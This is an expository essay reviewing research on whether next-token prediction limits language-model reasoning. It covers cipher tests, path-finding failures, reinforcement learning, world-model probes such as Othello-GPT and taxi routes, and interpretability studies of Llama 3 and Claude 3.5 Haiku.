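Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reject the assumption that a model learns only what its objective requires. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* criticises calling a model "just" a next-token predictor without saying which capacity it lacks. Like Alexander, they compare training with evolution, and they joke that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". They exempt Bender and Koller, who name a specific capacity and argue that models lack it.

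Hussain and colleagues concede that the comparison with evolution is imperfect, since our ancestors' surroundings may have been a richer source of learning than text. They also compare language models to the brain, which, according to several prominent theories, learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. If learning by prediction ruled out thought, those theories would imply that people don't think either.

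Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks the closer human parallel to next-token prediction is the brain's prediction of its next sensation. He compares evolution to the AI company, which chooses a learning method. He suggests that a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". He admits this is oversimplified. A child also acts and sees what happens, which a model in pretraining never does.

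Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the difference between text and sensation is fundamental. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he said that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite. Nobody can list every possible next moment of a video and give each one a probability, so he favours a different design for learning about the physical world. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as developers use to train the largest language models. If he is right, text prediction is a poor way to learn physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table. His objection applies less to algebra or programming, which are already written in symbols.

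### How much does good prediction require?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputed the premise that matching text takes only statistics about its form. In his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Scientists can write a paper's results section by running an experiment and recording what happened, but a model that has to predict that section must work out how the experiment would go. His most extreme example is a list in which each line gives a hash and then the text it came from. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to reverse. The person who made the list only had to compute hashes, while a perfect predictor would have to reverse them.

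Hussain and colleagues similarly argue that because writers have aims, a model that represents those aims can better predict what they will write next. Experiments on board games and maps test whether models build representations of what underlies the text.

Neither reply shows that any particular model has learned to reason. The comparison with evolution shows only what is possible. Yudkowsky's argument is about what perfect prediction would require, and real models' predictions are far from perfect. For example, no model has learned to reverse secure hashes, however many appear in its training data.

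The loss also gives little weight to reasoning. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, and that making the inference raises the probability a model assigns to that token from 0.01 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.69, but the average over the thousand tokens falls by only about 0.004. Grammar, topic and stock phrases affect many more tokens, so a model can reduce its loss a great deal before it learns to make such inferences. The small reward for inference remains after the easier gains have run out, which is one reason larger models with more training might learn it, though experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

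### Embers of autoregression

If prediction shapes what a model learns, it should leave traces even on tasks where the likelihood of a text ought to be irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (Autoregression is the prediction of each item in a sequence from the earlier ones.) They derive their hypothesis from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

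When a task has one right answer, P(input | output) should be zero for every other answer, so how common the right answer is as text shouldn't matter. But a network that has learned the task imperfectly will treat several answers as possible, and P(output) then favours whichever of them looks most like ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave as if it computed these terms separately, not that it does.

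The main example in "Embers of Autoregression" is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded messages with this shift correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, and 13% of the time when it was a jumble of words. Some of its mistakes replaced the correct word with a more likely one, such as "own" for "owl" in the phrase "of their owl", and "others" for "otters".

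The size of the shift mattered even more. With ordinary sentences as answers, GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for a shift of one and 76% for a shift of three, which Julius Caesar famously used, but only 2% for a shift of two. A person who can shift letters by one place and by three can also shift them by two. GPT-4 evidently had no general procedure for shifting letters that it could apply when it answered directly, only a narrower ability tied to the versions that people write about.

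McCoy and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. Both models could spell nearly all of 1,000 test words, so their errors didn't come from not knowing which letters the tokens contain. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order much better than into reverse order (80% against 32%), and alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often in web text. It sorted numbers equally well in ascending and descending order, which come up at similar rates. The cipher results fit this link with frequency less well, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with 13, although 13 is the most common in web text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the smaller shifts appear more often in texts that explain how ciphers work.

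These results are good evidence that the training objective matters. They don't show that the tasks are impossible for a predictor, and McCoy and colleagues explicitly claim only that some cases are harder than others. They also asked the models to answer without step-by-step working, and such working can raise accuracy substantially.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought. The performance gaps between common and rare tasks shrank. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words only 3% of the time, while o1 did so 99.9% of the time. But o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Even when its accuracy was almost perfect,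 it sometimes wrote a longer chain of thought for the rarer task. When every word on a list began with "i", which made sorting harder, o1 was again better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

The preview dates from September 2024, so the percentages are no guide to current models. The comparison with GPT-4 still shows that further training and working through problems in writing can greatly weaken the effect without removing it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a component that runs ordinary program code might remove it. A model that can write and run a short decoding program should do no worse with a shift of two than with a shift of three.

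### Do errors compound?

LeCun has also argued that a system which generates text one token at a time must become unreliable over long outputs, because each token builds on the ones before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan give a minimal version of the argument. If the probability of an error at each token is e, the probability that n tokens contain no error is:

P(no error in n tokens) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. A long proof or program would be almost hopeless.

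The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the formula's assumption that every token has the same chance of error, independently of the rest. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine problems out of ten, and has an error rate of 0.01 per token on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but it completes about 90% of its answers without error, whether they run to 1,000 tokens or 10,000. Errors do tend to cluster like this, because a difficult problem or a missing fact affects many tokens at once.

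The formula also treats every error as final, but a model can write a wrong step, notice it and correct it. If it catches 99% of its errors before they do harm, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the chance of success over 10,000 tokens rises from 0.005% to about 90%. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that separate software can help by checking the work and going back to an earlier point when it finds a mistake. Their version of the formula also assumes that only one sequence of tokens is right, whereas most questions have many acceptable answers.

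The formula isn't specific to language models. It would apply equally to a Soar agent choosing one operator at a time, or to a person following a long recipe, if neither could recover from a mistake. The argument holds only as a warning about very long tasks. With a lasting error rate of 0.00001 per token, the chance of success over a million tokens is again only 0.005%. Reliability over such lengths depends on how well a system detects its own mistakes, which we can't determine from the training objective alone.

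### A task that prediction fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the compounding argument understates the problem, because it assumes that the model has already learned to predict each token accurately. They built a task on which a model trained by next-token prediction fails to learn even this.

The task is to find a path through a set of numbered points, where several arms lead outwards from one starting point. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

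- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model's input lists the nine links in random order rather than arm by arm, followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct output is 4, 8, 2, 7. An easy way to find this path is to work backwards from the goal, finding the link that leads to each number, until reaching the start.

Prediction training makes this method hard to learn for the following reason.

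1. During training, the model sees the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing.
2. Once the model can see "4, 8", it can predict 2 by finding the link that begins with 8. It can predict 7 in the same way. Neither step requires any knowledge of the goal.
3. This shortcut fails only at the first choice, where three links begin with 4. To choose correctly, the model has to know which arm ends at 7.
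4. The later tokens could have taught the model to represent whole arms. Since the shortcut already predicts them, they no longer do so, and the first choice alone has to teach the model to look ahead. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this as a crucial early decision that gets too little training signal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. After training, a model that relies on it picks an arm at random and follows it without error to the end, even if it's the wrong arm. Two sizes of GPT-2 did no better than chance, even with only two arms of five points each. Neither did Mamba, a network of a different design, and more training data didn't help.

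In the three-arm example, a model that uses the shortcut has a loss of −log(1/3), or 1.10, at the first choice, while a model that looks ahead has a loss of zero. The correct method therefore has the lower loss, but training doesn't find it. This is a more serious problem than compounding errors, because checking can't recover a plan that the model never learned to make.

It is uncertain how far the problem extends. Frydenlund reproduced the failure with small transformers and two million training examples. He then removed the shortcut by training a model to output only the first choice, and it still failed. The goal alone seems to be too weak a clue for learning the graph's structure. But when he listed each arm's links together and in order, and named the goal before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five, even with teacher forcing. When he scrambled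 the links again, every run failed. So the way the graph is presented is part of the difficulty, along with the prediction objective.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that similar failures affect harder tasks that need foresight, such as writing stories, but the path-finding results don't establish this. The path-finding task isolates one decision, while ordinary text contains explanations, plans and worked examples that might teach a model to look ahead. The failure also depends on the order of the answer, since the model learned the task easily when it had to give the path backwards, from goal to start. A model that can write a chain of thought could trace the path backwards, then copy it out in the right order, if something in its training had taught it to.

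### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning on checked answers could provide such training. The model builds on its own tokens, so there is no teacher forcing. If it traces a path backwards or catches an earlier mistake, and this leads to a right answer, it earns a reward. OpenAI hasn't published the details of how it trained o1, but *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) conjectures that much of o1's improvement came from maximising reward instead of only minimising prediction error.

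The reward also carries information that text alone lacks. In Bender and Koller's Java example, the model is trained on code but never on the results of running it. When developers reward a model for programs that pass their tests, the score depends on what the programs do. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, so it doesn't cover models trained in this way. However, the extra information is limited to programs, mathematics and other subjects where answers are easy to check automatically, and a model can earn the reward without any contact with the physical objects that words refer to.

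Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this training adds abilities or only draws out those the base model gained in pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions trained on checked answers, counting a problem as solved if any one of k attempts was right. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. They concluded that the training had mainly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. However, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that, after longer training on a wider range of tasks, their model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

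A short calculation shows how the first result can arise. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, though it could already produce a solution. Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining to make success likely enough in the first place. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, success is so rare that there is almost nothing to reward.

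However, the test with many attempts can't cleanly separate new abilities from old ones. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail in 256. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. The test would count this as a new ability, although the base model could already do every step. Short numerical answers create the opposite problem, since a base model with hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. With unlimited attempts, even a program that picks tokens at random will eventually write any proof.

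Neither outcome supports the sceptic's argument from the training objective. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already had, trained models' reasoning came largely from predicting text. If it adds new abilities, current models have learned from more than matching text, so the argument's first premise is false for them.

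## Do language models represent the world that their text describes?

Sceptics who argue from the training objective must also assume that matching text requires only statistics about its form. Researchers can test this assumption by training a network on sequences from a small domain and looking inside it for a representation of what the sequences describe. Such a representation is a world model if it captures the domain's state and how it changes, in a form the network can use for prediction and planning.

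World models matter because planning requires predicting the results of actions before taking them. When a Soar agent simulates moving block B and finds that this would undo its tower, it relies on a model of what moves do. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used a similar division of labour in *World Models* (2018), where a large neural network learned to model the environment and a small controller then learned to act with its help. LeCun's proposed alternative to language models is also built around a learned world model. A network that could only continue familiar strings would have no such model to plan with.

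### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello as a small world whose state is easy to check. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. Because a disc may change colour several times, a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not each disc's current colour.

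Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are filled at the start. The researchers didn't give the network the rules or tell it how the squares were arranged. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction on new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't simply memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

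They then trained probes, small classifiers that use the network's internal activity to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

### Changing the represented board

An accurate probe shows that information about the board is present, but the network might not use it. A powerful probe might even work out part of the board itself from traces of the move list. Li and colleagues therefore went on to change the representation:

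1. They ran the network on part of a game and read off the board with the probe.
2. They adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported a different colour on one square.
3. They let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Suppose it is Black's turn, A4 is empty, B4 is white and C4 is black. Black can play at A4 because this traps the disc on B4. If the researchers change B4 to black in the representation, a disc at A4 no longer traps anything in that row, so the network should stop predicting A4 unless another line makes the move legal. A network that worked out legal moves without using this representation would still predict A4, because the move list has not changed.

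Over 1,000 such changes, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both legal moves left out and illegal moves included, compared with 2.68 if the changes had had no effect. The method worked equally well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, averaging 0.06 errors, so memorised games can't explain the result. The researchers had to repeat each change in several layers because later layers partly restored the original board.

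Their simplest probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's activity, had failed, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that these probes failed because the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Simple probes trained to detect ownership were 99.6% accurate, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the network may represent that information in a different form from the one the researchers tested.

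Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict legal moves. Changing the representation of the board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

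The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### A test with taxi routes

Predicting legal moves in a game is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a variant of Connect Four on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A move is legal if its column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

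They propose a stricter test. Suppose two taxis are going to the same hotel. One drives east and then north, the other north and then east, and both arrive at the same junction. Whatever streets are open to one taxi from there are open to the other. In general, if routes s₁ and s₂ lead to the same junction, then for every continuation c:

s₁ followed by c is possible if and only if s₂ followed by c is possible

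A network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. The test takes continuations that the network accepts after the first route and checks whether it also accepts them after the second. A network with a coherent map should pass, because its predictions would depend on where the taxi is and not on how it got there.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". They trained some networks on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. The researchers then added detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with random legal ones.

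| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-junction score (maximum 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

They also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map, so occasional errors couldn't explain the result. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

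### Does the network lack a map or lose its place?

That conclusion was too strong for the network trained on random walks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in this network's internal activity. For 99.6% of junctions, they could detect from the activity when the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they took cases where the taxi was one turn from its destination and changed its represented position to another junction, also one turn away but in a different direction. For 94% of the junctions they could test, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in more than half the trials.

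They traced the bad directions to a different fault. The network has to represent thousands of junctions in a limited space, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current junction is weak, another junction can become more active, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal only at that other junction. This happens mainly on long rides, at positions still far from the destination. These make up 0.1% of positions in training but 5.4% in the test.

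The same-junction test also measured this problem. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network represented both taxis at the correct junction. When the researchers kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Artificially strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the score on the original test from 0.52 to 0.69 and improved performance with detours.

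However, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of junctions in one of the two networks trained on shortest routes and 17% in the other. These networks do represent the direction of the destination, which helps to explain how they find good routes with such a poor map. They fail on detours, as one would expect if they represent which way to head but not where the streets are.

A planner needs a correct map and has to track its position on it. The reanalysis affects what engineers should fix, but it doesn't show that the random-walk network navigates reliably. Even with its position signal strengthened throughout, the network failed 28% of the rides with the hardest detours.

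### Orbits without gravity

A network might represent the current state of a domain without having learned the law that governs it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Kepler could predict orbits because he knew they were ellipses. Newton explained them with a force that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

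A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. It was then trained to predict forces, using the true values at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, but its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger experiment, software searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces. For one sample of solar systems it found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and for other samples it found different formulas. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law of gravitation every time.

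A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it might be impossible to calculate the force from the orbit alone. In the larger experiment, however, the network also received two true values from each test orbit, so it only had to account for the change in distance. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again didn't recover Newton's law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiment's design was partly to blame. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training. When their network was given 100 earlier positions, simple probes could recover the shape of the ellipse from its activity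 almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two earlier positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

The network with the longer view also predicted orbits more accurately. If every orbit in the data is an ellipse, a network can predict positions from the ellipse alone, so prediction training puts little pressure on it to represent force. Newton's law becomes more useful when the tasks vary. The success with two positions also depended on every simulated sun having the same mass. If the masses had varied, as in the original study, two positions wouldn't have been enough to work out how strong the sun's gravity was. Liu and colleagues only used probes, so they haven't shown that the network uses the force it represents.

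### Do these results apply to frontier models?

The small networks show that predicting sequences can produce a world model that the network uses. This refutes the claim that prediction can teach only surface statistics. The small networks don't show that a large language model has a similar model of a kitchen or a company, because kitchens and companies have no short list of possible states and no fixed set of legal moves.

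The kind of training data seems to matter a lot. Random walks produced a much better map than shortest routes, and the 2024 study found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games passed the equivalent of the same-junction test, while one trained on championship games did badly and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. The random datasets were also larger, but the routes with altered street lengths outnumbered the plain shortest routes by ten to one and produced no better map. Human text is more like championship games than random walks, because people mostly write about sensible actions. But it also includes maps, rule books and physics textbooks, which explicitly state what these small networks had to infer.

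A language model that can state Newton's law may still not apply it. The orbit study included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in mid-2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces, and most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and combined several difficulties, including recognising the quantity and doing hundreds of calculations in text, so it is weak evidence about whether the models could use the law when asked to.

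*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that large models tended to wait until they were asked about a box and then gather the relevant parts of the text, instead of updating a complete picture of the situation after each event. This can give correct answers, but the models have no up-to-date picture before the question. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on new patterns that appeared only in the input. Models with publicly available parameters often represented these patterns internally but struggled to use them. Leading commercial reasoning models, whose internals the researchers could not examine, were also unreliable.

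*From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models further trained to predict what happens in text-based environments can keep a consistent state over many steps and help agents learn more efficiently. The benefit depended on how complex the environment was and how well the training data covered it.

A language model can also write a world model as a program that a harness could run. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested this with recent models, including Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 134 working programs for games, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version, and the most common fault was extra structure. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a situation can often be formalised in several reasonable ways. The test also measures a different ability from representing the world internally, because a model could write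 a good simulator without having one inside it.

None of these studies repeats the full Othello experiment on a frontier model. That would mean reading the model's internal representation of a complex situation, changing that representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Outside researchers can't do this with commercial models unless the developers give them access to the models' internal activity.

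### What "partial world model" can mean

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a more exact definition of a world model in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its computation passes through a representation of the robot's place on a floor plan, and this representation is enough to determine the commands. They also require that the representation not be a trivial result of the data or the task. For example, a network that receives coordinates as input doesn't qualify just because it contains them.

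A world model can be partial because it leaves out distinctions. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to reconstruct the board, and the reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but exactly the right legal moves. Such a network treats two boards alike if the same moves are legal on both. The taxi network trained on random walks also gives similar representations to junctions with the same legal turns, which makes many of its mistakes about position harmless. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller network trained on random walks learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell junctions apart, so a coarse model may be a stage on the way to a finer one. Coarse distinctions may still be useful for other tasks. When an Othello transformer was trained to say which colour had more discs, earlier prediction training raised its accuracy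 from 75% to 96%.

A network's representation of the world can also be partial because it works only under some conditions, like the taxi network's map on long rides, or because the network uses it only for some tasks. The orbit network could predict a planet's next position, but that didn't help it predict the force on the planet. A network may also represent the present state without being able to work out what an action would change. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests testing whether a model can revise an object's properties after an event and then use the revised state to predict or choose an action.

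The claim that a language model "has a partial world model" is informative only if it specifies the domain, the distinctions the world model captures, the conditions under which it works and the tasks that use it. Planning is especially demanding because it involves states that may never have come up in training. Othello-GPT's correct predictions on impossible boards show that a learned representation can handle such states in a simple game, but the taxi networks show that nearly perfect performance on ordinary routes doesn't guarantee this.

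## Do language models reason in steps internally or combine shortcuts?

A world model gives a network something to reason about, but reasoning also requires combining pieces of information and using the results in later steps. Critics of neural networks have argued since the 1980s that only a system with structured symbols can do this reliably.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988). They observed that mental abilities come in related groups, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Anyone who can conclude "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can draw the same kind of conclusion from any other pair of statements. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that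 thoughts have parts. If a mind stores a thought as a structure such as LOVES(John, Mary), in which each part has a role, then swapping the names produces the other thought, and a rule that operates on the structure works for any names.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lacked this kind of structure because they only linked whole patterns of activity to one another. A network might learn to handle "John loves Mary" and still fail on "Mary loves John". It could be trained on both, but nothing about networks in general guaranteed that one ability would come with the other. They would say that a network that did contain structured symbols, and rules for operating on them, merely implemented a symbol system, as transistors implement a program. The symbols would then explain its thinking, and the network would belong to Marr's implementational level.

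This argument predicts failures like GPT-4's uneven results on shift ciphers, but it does not settle whether training could produce a network that implements a symbol system.

### Variables inside Llama 3

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of such a system in Llama3-70B, a model whose parameters Meta has published. The researchers gave the model short sequences of unrelated words, such as "cat lamp cat, red tooth red, sun fork", and checked whether it continued with "sun". In this example the third word repeats the first (ABA), and in other problems it repeated the second (ABB). The words were chosen at random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. After two complete examples, the model was right 95% of the time.

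The attention part of each transformer layer contains many heads, which work independently of one another. Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve the problem in turn:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example. At the second "cat", they find the match with the first word and pass on that word's position instead of its identity. The network now represents "cat" as the item that came first, which amounts to a variable, A.
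2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads check which variable completed the earlier examples, and predict that A comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that A stands for in the current example, which is "sun". A computer program does the same thing when it looks up the value of a variable.

Their most convincing test copies internal activity from one input to another. The second input, "lamp cat cat, tooth red red, fork sun", follows the ABB rule. It has the same right answer as the input above, "sun", and its completed examples end in the same words, "cat" and "red", but those words play different roles. Copying the activity of the heads in the first two groups from the second input into the first should therefore change nothing if those heads carry words. If they carry roles, the model should apply the ABB rule to "sun fork" and answer "fork", which is wrong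 for both inputs. The copied activity did push the model towards answers like "fork".

The heads were also necessary. Switching off those with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while similar damage from switching off other heads required removing almost all of them. Most of the heads with the strongest effects were not induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

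The variables weren't fully abstract, because the heads' output still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The task was also very simple, with only two rules and no nested structures. The result shows that a trained transformer can use variables, but not that it does so whenever it reasons. Gary Marcus had argued that networks would need symbol-processing machinery built in from the start. If Yang and colleagues are right, they don't, though Fodor and Pylyshyn may still have been right that abstract thought needs symbols of some kind.

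### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for intermediate steps in how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, handles more ordinary tasks. Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement network to imitate the model's feed-forward parts using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given input, the researchers traced how features strengthened or weakened one another, all the way to the output. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by changing the same features in that model.

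Given the input "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals.

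The researchers then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the text. A memorised sentence can't explain this, because the later part of the computation evidently took whichever state was represented and found its capital. However, the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

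Another experiment comes closer to showing the recombinable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. The model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used separate groups of features for finding an opposite, for the word to operate on, and for the language of the answer, and the researchers could change each group without disturbing the others. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English sentence, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. But they had to set the new features to about six times their normal strength, so the parts weren't as easy to exchange as symbols in a program.

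### Choosing the rhyme first

Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts a line, even though it writes one token at a time. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

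The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. So the model was working backwards from a goal, something the small networks trained to find paths through a graph had failed to learn. But the plan covered only one line, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

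The researchers' method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and they chose the published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement network doesn't explain why attention heads gather information from one position and not another, and this seems to be where a crucial step happened in the experiment with opposites. The examples show that multi-step mechanisms exist in the model, but not that they are common. The model may handle the unexplained inputs with longer reasoning, more shortcuts or both.

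### How models add

To add 36 and 59, the same model used two pathways in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. This method always works if the estimate is off by less than 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its response described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The model had learned from text to explain addition as people do, but training had shaped its actual calculation separately. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it works, even when the answer is right.

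The feature for the memorised fact about 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where there was no plus sign. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The model had learned a piece of arithmetic it could reuse, although not the method taught in schools.

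In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic more systematically in four models with public parameters, including two versions of Llama 3. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of the correct answers to problems such as "226 − 68 =". Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction problem whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of the answers that fitted it.

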